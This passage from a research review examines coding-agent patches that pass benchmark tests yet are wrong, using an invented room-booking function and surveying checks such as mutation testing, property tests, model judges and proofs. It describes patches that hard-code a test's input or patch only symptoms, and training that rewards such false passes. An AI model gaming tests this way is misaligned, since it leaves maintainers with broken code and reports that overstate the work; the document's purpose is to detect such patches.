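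In the next task, the main constructor also had to accept text. The agent got this right when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused its earlier method and the new feature failed for the same reason. Reusing existing code is normally good practice, but here it copied the error into a second function.

Pan and colleagues' other example is meant to show that a passing patch can still cause trouble. In parse_crontab, which reads timetables for scheduled jobs, the agent had to make the code work under Python 3. The code used `xrange`, a Python 2 function whose Python 3 equivalent is `range`. The developer made `xrange` another name for `range` throughout the file:

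```python
xrange = range      # developer: once, for the whole file under Python 3
```

The agent changed only the code the task exercised. Both patches passed the tests for this change and the next one. Later, the project's developers added code that used `xrange`. In the agent's version, that name no longer existed under Python 3, so 8 of the 10 tests in an unrelated task about weekdays failed.

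The researchers say the agent fixed only the symptoms, but the example is questionable. Anyone who added a line with `xrange` to the agent's version would have got an error at once and written `range` instead. The failure seems to have arisen because the experiment combined the agent's patch with code written for a different version of the file. (It is also unclear how that code got there, since the researchers say they leave out the changes between those they selected.) An agent can therefore lose points for solving a problem differently from the developers, even if a real project could have built on its solution without difficulty.

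### When people do the maintaining

In these experiments an agent always makes the next change, but in real projects a person usually does. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that humans make 88.6% of the later modifications to code that agents wrote under human supervision, and 85.7% of the later modifications to code written by the autonomous agent Devin.

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested human maintainers directly in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

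The second group of developers took about as long to extend the code whether or not the first group had used AI, and the quality of their code did not differ significantly. Any advantage of the AI-assisted code was at most small and very uncertain. Only valid solutions went on to the second phase, so the experiment mainly tests whether working code is harder to extend when AI helped to write it. The SWE-Maintain cases in which all earlier tests passed are similar in that respect, and so are their results.

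The experiment by Borg and colleagues is weaker evidence about today's agents because it ran in late 2024, when most assistants completed lines or answered questions and a developer decided what to keep. The participants also worked on a single small task, whereas the agents in SlopCodeBench accumulated untidy code over several rounds without anyone reviewing it.

Using a coding agent may also weaken people's understanding of the code, which no measure of the code would reveal. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. When they had to extend it without the agent, they lost most of their initial advantage. Agents in SlopCodeBench and SWE-Maintain have no such understanding to lose, because they start every task afresh.

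Data from real projects are more reassuring but harder to interpret. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) followed more than 1,000 files in 100 popular projects. People changed the AI-generated files less often than the human-written ones. Changes to the AI-generated files most often added features, while changes to the human-written files most often fixed bugs. The agents' code may have had fewer bugs, or the agents may have worked on less important parts of the projects, where fewer people run into bugs or bother to fix them.

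Human and agent maintainers probably have trouble with different things. A person has to read a 240-line function slowly and may lose track of it, while an agent can easily reread it. On tasks that the agents in SWE-Maintain solved from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) when starting from their own code. But a person who notices that a function drops line endings may stop and ask whether that is intended, whereas the agent in python_unidiff took it as a pattern to follow.

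### Hidden defects or poor form

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain seem to report different results for patches that pass their tests. In CodeThread, every first patch had passed its tests, yet success on the next issue fell by 5.5 points. In SWE-Maintain, the measured drop for code that passed was 1.4 points, and the true drop may have been zero.

The designs may explain this. In CodeThread, the agent has to rewrite the functions that the next issue is about, so any hidden difference is in the code that issue concerns. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks don't depend on the earlier changes. The cases in which agents had passed all earlier tests were also easier, since agents did more than twice as well on them as on the rest even when they started from the developers' code. The models differed too, and GPT-5 showed no overall drop even in CodeThread.

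Other research suggests that the form of the code matters more. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026), models reorganised 5,000 Python programs from programming competitions. The models preserved a program's behaviour more often when its original code scored high on CodeHealth, a measure of how easy code is for humans to understand. The company CodeScene developed CodeHealth and employs two of the researchers, so it has an interest in this result.

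*From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) reports that agents given guidance based on CodeHealth did better than agents given a basic instruction when the code was already in good shape. At a score of 9 out of 10, the guided agents led by 26 to 34 points. At a score of 5, they led by only 1 point for C++ and trailed by 8 for Java and 25 for Python. They attempted larger reorganisations, which more often broke something when the code was bad. The study had few programs with such low scores, so the exact figures are uncertain.

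Neither result proves that poor form causes the errors. Hard problems tend to produce complicated programs, and agents may fail because of the problem's difficulty rather than the program's form. But the results are a reason not to dismiss form just because moderate differences in it had little effect in SWE-Maintain.

Bad form can also cause defects. Suppose an agent's first patch works but is so tangled that the agent's second patch breaks the first feature. When the third task begins, SWE-Maintain records an inherited test failure, although the tangled code was the original cause. Sorting cases by whether earlier tests pass therefore understates the effect of form, because it removes cases where bad form has already led to bad behaviour.

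A direct test would start with three versions of the same program: one that is tidy and correct, one that behaves identically but contains duplicated code and oversized functions, and one that is tidy but has a hidden defect. Agents and people would then make the same series of changes to each version. The prompts in SlopCodeBench come close to producing the tidy and messy versions, but they changed how the agents worked as well as how the code looked.

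Until someone runs such a test, the evidence favours hidden behaviour as the main cause of trouble in the next one or two changes, at least when an agent makes them. The evidence is much weaker for longer periods. A duplicated price conversion does no harm until someone changes the original, which may not happen within three changes. SWE-Maintain also leaves out updates that only change a dependency, and a NumPy update would have broken Claude 2's patch for scikit-learn.

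## Checks that separate a principled patch from a lucky one

A lucky patch often stops working when something changes that a principled patch would not depend on, so a reviewer can tell them apart by making such a change on purpose. The obvious things to vary are the program's inputs, the wording of the issue, the code around the patch, and the version of a library the code uses. Comparing a patch with the gold patch, as PatchDiff does, also finds inputs that expose a lucky patch, but outside a benchmark there is usually no gold patch.

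### Three patches for one bug

An invented example shows what each check can catch. A studio rents out a rehearsal room day and night, and bands may share it, so bookings can overlap. Each booking is a start and an end in minutes after midnight. This function adds up how long the room is in use:

```python
def busy_minutes(bookings):
    """Minutes for which the room is in use."""
    total = 0
    last_end = 0
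    for start, end in sorted(bookings):
        if start < last_end:          # overlaps an earlier booking
            start = last_end
        total += end - start
        last_end = end
    return total
```

An issue reports that bookings from 0 to 60 and from 10 to 30 give 30 minutes instead of 60. The function moves the second booking's start to 60, which gives the booking a length of −30. It then sets `last_end` back to 30, as if the room were free from then on. The cause is that `last_end` should hold the latest end so far, but it holds the end of the most recent booking. Here are three patches:

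```python
# Principled patch: add this after "start = last_end", inside the if block
            end = max(end, last_end)

# Guard: never add a negative length
        total += max(0, end - start)

# Hard-coded value: add this at the top of the function
    if bookings == [(0, 60), (10, 30)]: return 60
```

The fail-to-pass test checks the reported example, and the pass-to-pass test checks that bookings from 0 to 60 and from 30 to 90 give 90. All three patches pass both tests. If every booking ends after it starts, the guard can go wrong only with three or more bookings. For example, adding a third booking from 40 to 50 to the reported example raises the guard's total to 70, because `last_end` still moves back to 30.

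### Tests that the project wrote later

Projects keep adding tests after they accept a fix, often because users found a mistake that the reviewers had missed. Running these later tests on an old patch checks it on inputs that turned out to matter.

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents Foresight-SWE, a benchmark of 212 pairs of pull requests. In each pair, the first pull request completed a task but introduced a defect, and the second repaired it. In one pair, a contributor to pytest changed how it recognises virtual environments, which are separate folders of installed libraries. The new code looked for a standard marker file. Conda environments lacked this file, so pytest began to collect test files from installed packages. The problem surfaced 23 days later.

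An agent gets only the first task, but its patch has to pass the tests from both pull requests. On average, 11 models completed the first task 60.7% of the time but passed both sets of tests only 14.8% of the time. About three quarters of the patches that would have counted as successes therefore failed the later tests. The models could usually fix the defect once it was described to them, with an average success rate of 91.2%.

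The benchmark includes only pairs in which the first human patch fails the later tests, so the human developers would score zero. These results therefore don't show that agents are less careful than people, and the three-quarters figure is not an error rate for ordinary tasks. The benchmark has an unusual advantage because a model that has memorized the first human patch will reproduce its defect and fail.

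Prompting the models to look ahead raised Claude Opus 5's score by 11.3 percentage points, but such prompts often made models worse at the original task. Popular code-review instructions didn't help.

Replaying tests takes little effort, but it requires a later history, which doesn't exist yet when a maintainer has to decide on a new patch. It also misses every defect that nobody has reported. If the studio's next test used bookings from 0 to 60 and from 20 to 40, it would catch the hard-coded value but not the guard.

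### Planting faults to test the tests

*Mutation testing* looks for weaknesses in the tests. A program makes small changes to correct code, producing *mutants*, and runs the tests on each. If a mutant passes them all, the tests would probably accept a patch with the same fault. A programmer or model then writes a test that the correct code passes and the mutant fails, and runs it on the patches.

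Deleting `sorted` from the principled version of `busy_minutes` creates a mutant that still passes both tests, because they list the bookings in order. A new test with the reported bookings in reverse order catches this mutant and the hard-coded patch, but not the guard. Changing `<` to `<=` also creates a mutant that passes both tests, but it behaves exactly like the original on any valid input. Such *equivalent mutants* reveal no weakness in the tests, and telling them from real faults is one of the main difficulties of mutation testing.

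In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied mutation testing to SWE-bench Verified. They made mutants of the gold patches with 32 kinds of mechanical edit and with the language model GPT-5 mini. At least one mutant survived in 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). Mechanical mutants survived in only 50 tasks and model-written mutants, which can change several related parts of the code at once, in 380.

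One Django task was to change how the function `escape()` formats text. Another function, `urlize()`, reverses that formatting before it processes web addresses, so it had to change too. The agent TRAE updated only `escape()` and passed because the tests never ran `urlize()`. A mutant with a faulty `urlize()` passed for the same reason. The researchers' tool then generated a test to catch the mutant, and that test also caught TRAE's patch.

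The tool added tests to 211 tasks, which lowered the scores of the top ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. It produced no acceptable test for the other 174 tasks with survivors. Some of those survivors may be equivalent to the gold patch despite the filters, so the true share of tasks with weak tests may be below 77%.

The new tests may also reject correct patches. To prevent this, Li and colleagues discarded any test that failed after they renamed variables or rearranged loops in the gold patch. These rewrites preserve all of the gold patch's behavior, including behavior the issue doesn't specify, so they can't expose tests that wrongly require it. Li and colleagues used a language model as a second filter to find those tests.

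*SWEPatchTest* (2026) judges a set of tests against several correct patches and several incorrect ones. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) measures how lax a test is by the share of mutants that pass it but fail the project's own test. This is more demanding than only requiring a test to fail before the fix and pass after it, but it assumes that the project's own test is strict enough.

### Properties and relations

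A *property-based test* states something that should be true for all valid inputs and tries it on many generated ones. As Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, explain, it takes a property, a generator of valid inputs, and an *oracle*, a way to decide whether the output is right. For the studio, the total should equal the number of different minutes that the bookings cover:

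```python
busy_minutes(bookings) == len({m for s, e in bookings for m in range(s, e)})
```

With enough random lists of up to five bookings, this check catches both the guard and the hard-coded value. If the generator never makes more than two bookings, the guard always passes.

A weak property is even less useful. For example, all three patches satisfy the requirement that the total never be negative or exceed the combined length of the bookings, but so does the original faulty function.

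Models often write such properties. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes an experiment by Vikram and colleagues in which model-written properties were frequently trivial, such as checking the type of a result, or simply false. Newer systems have found real faults. Naziri and colleagues used two of them on ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23. These were faults in existing programs, so the results don't show how many bad patches such tests would catch.

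*Metamorphic testing* compares the outputs for related inputs, as *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) describes, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Moving every booking ten minutes later shouldn't change the total. On the reported example, this check exposes the hard-coded patch, whose answer drops from 60 to 30. The guard passes this check because its mistake doesn't depend on the time of day. Adding a booking that lies inside an existing one shouldn't change the total either, and testing this catches the guard.

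For a real patch, these properties have to come from a source such as the pull request's text. *PatchGuru* (2026) describes a tool that uses this text to write an executable check. An earlier tool, Testora, runs generated tests on the code before and after a patch and checks the differences against the text. Neither tool needs a gold patch, but both depend on how fully the programmer described the change.

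### A different issue text or different code

Changing the issue description tests the model more than the patch, because the model has to try the task again. *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025) describes systematic ways to rewrite task and issue descriptions. If the studio's issue used different bookings as its example and the model hard-coded those instead, then its first patch was clearly fitted to the original example.

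Evaluators can also rewrite the project without changing its behaviour. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) lists suitable edits, such as renaming local variables, swapping the branches of an `if` statement and adding code that never runs. These edits don't change the test files, so the benchmark can still grade the patch. A model that solves the original task but repeatedly fails the rewritten one may have relied on familiar wording or on memory. Evaluators need to run each version several times to establish this pattern.

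Evaluators can test an existing patch under changed conditions without running the model again. If the studio's program passes the same bookings as a tuple instead of a list (both Python sequence types), the hard-coded comparison no longer matches, while the other two patches are unaffected.

Another check is to run a patch with newer versions of the libraries it uses, although `busy_minutes` uses no outside library. Running Claude 2's scikit-learn patch with newer versions of NumPy would have exposed the problem with `np.bool`, and treating warnings as errors would have exposed it sooner. This check can't reveal a change that a library's developers haven't announced.

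### Language models as judges

A language model can read an issue and a patch and give a verdict within seconds. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared such verdicts with test results for 35 agents on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The judges saw the project's name, the issue and the patch. These are their median error rates across the agents:

| Judge | Failing patches accepted | Passing patches rejected |
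|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

On the same tasks, the judges' acceptance rate for failing patches was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. This can distort comparisons between versions of an agent. In one case, the share of tasks solved fell by 0.4 percentage points after an upgrade when measured by the tests, but rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points when measured by two of the judges. Showing judges the agent's own closing message didn't measurably increase false acceptances.

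Some of these errors may come from the tests, since SWE-bench Verified's tests also reject some correct patches, and no human reviewers have checked the disputed patches. The false acceptance rates were measured on patches that failed the tests. Wrong patches that passed are probably harder to catch, because their faults tend to be less obvious.

Models judge patches better when they have to trace the code. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) had models fill in a template with what each patch changes and how each test would run. In one example, two patches seem to produce the last two digits of a year in the same way. But one calls `format()`, which in that Django file is a function that expects a date, not Python's built-in, so it crashes when given a number. A model without the template assumed `format()` was the built-in and called the patches equivalent, while a model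 with the template looked up the definition.

On 200 patches, half of them correct according to the tests, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 93.0% accuracy with the template and 87.0% without it. But the model had access to the gold patch and the tests, and its task was to predict the test results. Even with perfect accuracy, it would accept every patch that passes the tests, so the method can replace running the tests but can't find errors the tests miss.

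*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared a judge with human raters, giving the judge grading criteria that humans had approved. The judge recognised 93% of the valid patches, but 35% of the patches it accepted were invalid. The human raters had also disagreed at first about 14 of the 22 invalid patches it accepted. *Abstain and Validate* (2025) describes a judge that uses the bug report to write a description of what a fix should do, then compares the patch with that description.

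A judge may still be useful for discarding bad patches. In *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), a judge meant to spare engineers from reading bad patches correctly rejected 72 of them in a benchmark, but it also rejected 11 acceptable ones.

### Testing the model's explanation

A reviewer can also ask the model what caused the bug and test its answer. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt that forbids an agent from editing anything until it has reproduced the failure, traced it to its origin and stated the cause as "a falsifiable claim about concrete lines".

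For the principled patch, the claim would be that `last_end` moves backwards when a booking ends before an earlier one. A programmer can check this by printing `last_end` before and after the patch. A model that wrote the guard might instead claim that the function adds negative lengths. That is true, but it isn't the whole cause, because the totals in the example with three bookings are still wrong once the negative lengths are gone.

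Bad patches often come from a wrong diagnosis. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) attributes 44% of the repair failures it analysed to this. In one case, the program closed its output when it should only have flushed it (written out any waiting data). The failing test was called `leftInputUnclosed`, and the model instead edited the line that closed the input.

Asking the same model again is a weak check. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) describes a model that gave the wrong condition as the cause, gave much the same explanation when asked a follow-up question, and then confirmed that it applied. Other models may not help much either. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), model reviewers are generally reliable about what goes wrong, but for several kinds of bug they are much less reliable about why. Tests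 written by the model are not always useful either, since *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) found that some never reach the faulty code.

Researchers can test whether a false belief led to a bad patch. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) looked for false claims in an agent's reasoning, replayed the run to just before the agent submitted its patch, and corrected the claim. If the agent then repaired the related defect, the study counted the link as confirmed. However, the correction also gives the agent a hint, and any request to revise might have led it to find the defect. Asking for a revision without correcting the claim would show how often the request alone is enough.

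### Proving a patch correct

A formal proof covers every input that a specification allows, including untested ones. For `busy_minutes`, the specification could require that, for any bookings with 0 ≤ start ≤ end, the function returns the number of different minutes they cover. The proof would show that after each booking, `total` is the number of minutes covered so far and `last_end` is the latest end so far. The principled patch keeps both true, but the guard makes `last_end` wrong when one booking lies inside another.

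In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) created specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For a matplotlib task about a histogram whose top is cut off, the specification requires the plotted area to contain every point and each of its sides to touch a point. The proofs rely on assumptions about the functions that the patch leaves unchanged, because proving everything the code calls would take too long.

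The researchers then tested Claude Opus 4.8 under several conditions, with ranges where they used three different proof systems:

| Condition | Tasks whose tests passed |
|---|---|
| Issue only | 85.0% |
| Model writes its own specification and checks its code against it | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| Model learns which functions to edit | 88.2% |
| Model receives a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

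Giving the model a correct specification helped considerably, but having it write its own did not. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by other models, and the rest usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour. The supplied specifications came from an agent that had seen the gold patch and the hidden tests, so they may have settled questions that the issue left open. That would explain some of the improvement.

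In the paper, models wrote new tests to distinguish each passing patch from the gold patch, and the score fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. The paper claims that a quarter of passing patches are flawed, but the 26.8-point drop is a share of all tasks and amounts to 31.5% of the patches that passed. The new tests, like PatchDiff, also detect differences from the gold patch, not all of which are errors, so failing them doesn't prove that a patch is flawed.

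A proof also shows only that code meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. A model that derives the specification partly from faulty code may describe the fault as intended, which is one reason *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) warns against treating every successful proof as a success. It is also impossible to prove that a specification matches what people meant by an issue.

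Better proofs don't automatically bring better patches. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained agents to submit a patch and a proof. In one setting, the share of complete proofs rose from 84.4% to 89.9%, but the rise in issues resolved, from 62.4% to 68.8%, could have been due to chance. In another setting, where the agent worked with a specialist, both rates clearly improved.

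Finally, proofs don't cover coding conventions. When Ma and colleagues extended their method to 266 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, it failed on 22 because the patches changed nothing that such a specification can describe. Most of those patches only renamed or moved code.

### Which patches survive

The table applies the checks to the three `busy_minutes` patches. The judge row is a guess, and the explanations row assumes that each model's stated reason matches its patch.

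| Check | Principled patch | Guard | Hard-coded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two original tests | passes | passes | passes |
| Later test with bookings 0–60 and 20–40 | passes | passes | fails |
| Test for the mutant without `sorted` | passes | passes | fails |
| Test for a mutant that resembles the guard | passes | fails | fails |
| Property: total lies within sensible limits | passes | passes | passes |
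| Property: total equals the minutes covered | passes | fails | fails |
| Relation: move all bookings by ten minutes | passes | passes | fails |
| Relation: add a booking inside another | passes | fails | fails |
| Bookings arrive as a tuple | passes | passes | fails |
| Model judge | probably passes | may pass | probably fails |
| Tested explanation | passes | fails | fails |
| Proof of the full specification | passes | fails | fails |

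Almost any variation exposes the hard-coded value. A check catches the guard only if it involves at least three bookings or examines `last_end` directly, and a reviewer would probably think of such a check only after understanding the cause.

### An order of checks by cost

A sensible order starts with the cheap checks and stops as soon as one reveals a confirmed error:

1. Run the project's whole test suite, with the newest versions of its libraries and any later tests. This takes only machine time.
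2. Vary the example in the issue by changing its values, order or type. A programmer can do this in minutes.
3. Ask a model judge. One call costs very little, but the error rates are too high for it to approve a patch alone. Tracing the code took Claude Opus 4.5 about 38 steps per patch.
4. Generate tests or random inputs. *Decided or Open?* (2026) reports 10.8 hours of computing for 99 groups of plausible patches, or about 6.5 minutes per group. Someone must still decide whether each failure is a real error.
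5. Use mutation testing to improve the tests. With the settings in *Probe to Generate*, one task can require more than 300 mutants, but the project can reuse the resulting tests on later patches.
6. Have a maintainer test the explanation and review the code. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), experts preferred one tool's patches to Codex's by a margin of 20%, a difference that automated checks had not revealed.
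7. Write a specification and prove the patch correct, if a mistake would be costly enough to justify the work.

A process score such as AgentLens's is also cheap when a trajectory is available, but it grades the run and not the patch.

### When the specification is silent

Suppose a band books the studio from 23:00 to 01:00, which the program stores as `(1380, 60)`. The principled patch returns −1320 minutes and the guard returns 0. The issue doesn't cover bookings that cross midnight, so the right answer might be 120 minutes, or 60 if the total is for one day, or an error if the program should store such bookings differently.

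The checks don't settle it either. The property-based test requires a result of 0 only because its author happened to count minutes with `range`, and `range(1380, 60)` is empty in Python. It would therefore reject the principled patch and accept the guard. The formal specification allows only bookings that end after they start, so the proof doesn't cover this one. A later test would settle it only because someone at the studio had by then decided what the result should be.

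Real issues have similar gaps. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, notes that an issue in SWE-bench may not fully specify even the root cause. More computation can find more inputs on which two patches differ, but a maintainer still has to decide which result is intended. A check that rejects a patch before the maintainer decides may only be enforcing a choice that the check's author made without noticing.

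## What a pass rate says about reliability

To estimate what share of tasks a model really solved, you have to take the false passes out of its benchmark score. Suppose a model scores 70% and 11% of its passing patches are wrong, the rate that Wang and colleagues estimated for three agents. The share of tasks with a correct, passing patch is then

0.70 × (1 − 0.11) = 62.3%.

The other 7.7% of tasks count as solved but aren't. The true success rate may still be above 62.3%, because tests also reject some correct patches.

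The 11% error rate applies only to patches that have passed the benchmark's hidden tests. In ordinary work those tests don't exist yet, because developers usually write them along with the fix. Someone who installs whatever the model submits should therefore expect closer to 62.3% of the patches to be correct, rather than 89%, unless the project's existing tests or a reviewer stop some of the bad ones.

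### Ten patches in a row

A project that uses an agent accepts many patches, and small error rates add up. If each accepted patch is wrong with probability 0.11, independently of the others, the chance that ten are all correct is

0.89<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.31.

The chance falls below one half at the sixth patch. The table repeats both calculations for other rates from this report and for a hypothetical rate of 2%:

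| Share of passing patches that are wrong | Tasks solved at a 70% score | Wrong patches expected in ten | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (hypothetical) | 68.6% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 11% (Wang and colleagues) | 62.3% | 1.1 | 31% |
| 20% (SWE-ABS) | 56.0% | 2.0 | 11% |
| 31% (Wang and colleagues, with undecided patches counted as wrong) | 48.3% | 3.1 | 2% |

Changing the assumed error rate shifts the estimated share of tasks solved by at most 20 percentage points, but it can lower the probability of ten correct patches from high to almost zero.

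### Where the calculation goes wrong

False passes aren't independent of one another. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time, so false passes cluster on particular tasks. An audit by Zhang, Xu and colleagues in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) shows this clustering. They had a small model attempt each task eight times and examined 1,854 different passing patches for 432 tasks. They found that 26.1% of the patches were wrong, but only 224 of the tasks (52%) had at least one wrong patch. If the errors had fallen at random, at least 57% of the tasks would have had one, however the patches were divided among them.

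Clustering matters for a project when its tasks resemble one another. Suppose that an agent's patches are wrong 2% of the time in half of all projects and 20% of the time in the other half. The average is still 11%, so a project can still expect 1.1 wrong patches in ten. But the chance that all ten are correct is now (0.98<sup>10</sup> + 0.80<sup>10</sup>) / 2, or 46%, compared with 31% if every project had an 11% error rate. The chance is higher because most of the wrong patches fall in half of the projects.

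Review also removes some wrong patches. If reviewers caught half of them and rejected no correct ones, 5.8% of the accepted patches would be wrong, and the chance that ten accepted patches were all correct would rise to 55%. How much review catches in practice is uncertain, and there is less of it than there used to be. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub collection received no review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where the share of pull requests reviewed by humans was lower for those written with AI than for others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate on pull requests written with AI, and to 46% on the rest.

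Finally, the 11% was measured on three particular agents. Zhang and colleagues' 26.1% comes from a model with 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and they counted a patch as wrong only if a program they ran showed that it had broken something. They couldn't tell whether another 37.3% were right or wrong. They also counted identical patches once, which may raise the share of wrong ones, since correct fixes are probably more alike than incorrect ones. A newer and stronger model could have a much lower rate, but that would need to be measured, since SWE-ABS rejected 20% of the passing patches from more recent agents.

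### What false passes teach a model

Developers also use tests to train coding models, so a false pass can affect the next model as well as the score of the current one. One common method is to collect runs by an existing model, keep those that passed and train a new model to imitate them. If 11% of the passing patches are wrong, about 1,100 of every 10,000 passing runs end in a wrong patch. Others reach a good patch wastefully, like many of AgentLens's Lucky Passes.

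In *reinforcement learning*, the model instead practises on tasks and receives a reward when its patch passes. A widely used version called GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts. In its simplest form, the training strengthens or weakens the behaviour in each attempt according to

reward − average reward of the group.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and pass, one is wrong and passes, and five fail. The average reward is 3/8, so each passing attempt gets +0.625 and each failing one gets −0.375. Training strengthens the wrong patch as much as the correct ones. If only the wrong patch passes, training strengthens only that patch. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

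Zhang and colleagues measured how such errors affect training. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built like SWE-bench, and then trained the same small model on different sets of 512 tasks, one drawn from the original collection and one from the tasks that survived the audit. They had mainly looked for tests that reject correct fixes, and found one in 55% of the tasks they judged. In one pandas task, for example, the model had to add a warning that a feature was going away. The issue didn't give any wording, but the hidden test accepted only the human programmer's exact sentence, so the training rewarded attempts that reproduced it. Models trained on the tasks that survived scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than models trained on the original collection.

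To reduce false passes, the researchers also built a version of the audited set with 493 new tests across 143 of the 512 tasks. The new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that had been passing, but they made no detectable difference to the scores, which changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points. The model didn't learn to pass the new tests either. In the two training runs where the researchers could check, it passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than a model trained without them.

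This result doesn't show that false passes are harmless in training, because three quarters of them remained. The final scores also come from benchmarks with weak tests, so if the training had taught the model to write correct patches in place of wrong ones that pass, the scores wouldn't reflect that improvement.

Training on short competition problems shows signs of greater harm. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped suddenly midway through training after the researchers mixed in problems with weak tests. The added problems came from unfiltered collections and may have differed in other ways, so the weak tests may not be the only cause. In the controlled experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), errors in the reward sometimes slowed learning, sometimes stopped it early and sometimes ruined the model. The pattern of the errors mattered, so the overall error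 rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. A model can learn to exploit errors that always favour the same kind of wrong answer, while random errors partly average out.

Stronger tests seem to have helped in this setting. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a training set with about 200 varied tests per problem and reports fewer false passes and a more robust model. Generating 200 tests is much easier for a competition problem, which states exactly what the output should be, than for a typical GitHub issue.

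### A company that doubled its output

If a tenth or more of passing patches are wrong, software might break more often at companies that rely on coding agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The study compared developers before and after they adopted AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone, and attributed a rise of about 1.46 times to the tools.

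A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it caused trouble. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. At the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer had grown 1.4 times, while all pull requests had grown 1.8 times. After submitting an AI-written change, a developer was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the next two weeks than a new feature.

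Bug fixes, however, grew 2.6 times, faster than any other kind of work the researchers report. They couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones written by AI. Engineers may have had more time to fix old bugs, or more bad code to repair.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

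### What a flat revert rate can show

Leaving aside reverts made for other reasons, the revert rate is the product of three numbers:

share of changes that are wrong × share of those that someone notices × share of noticed ones that people undo.

Suppose 11% of changes are wrong, and people notice a fifth of them within the period, revert a tenth of the ones they notice, and repair the rest. The revert rate is 0.22%. If the share of wrong changes doubles to 22% but people notice only a tenth of them, the revert rate is still 0.22%. Less thorough review could cause both shifts, by letting more errors through and leaving fewer people who know the code well enough to notice them.

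A flat revert rate is good evidence against a surge of changes that break something immediately, since people notice those quickly and reverting them is the fastest fix, but it is poor evidence about a duplicated price conversion or a check that some orders skip. He and colleagues similarly see no sudden drop in quality but say that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

The company's data also don't show how often AI-written changes were later reverted. Changes labelled as AI-written were about 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts themselves, but that figure only measures how often they undid earlier work.

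Reverts can provide little information even when researchers trace them to the original code. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed every line added to 182 open-source projects over a year. Reverts removed agents' lines at 1.42 times the rate for human lines, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 3.54, so the true rate could be little more than half the human rate or more than three times as high. Bug fixes are more common and showed a clearer difference, changing agents' lines at 1.51 times the human rate (interval 1.06 to 2.16). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones.

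### How often agents' code needs repair

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) counted how often a later pull request fixed a fault in an earlier one. It used a language model, checked against human judgements, to confirm each case. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests had needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Within the same project, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (interval 1.10 to 2.39).

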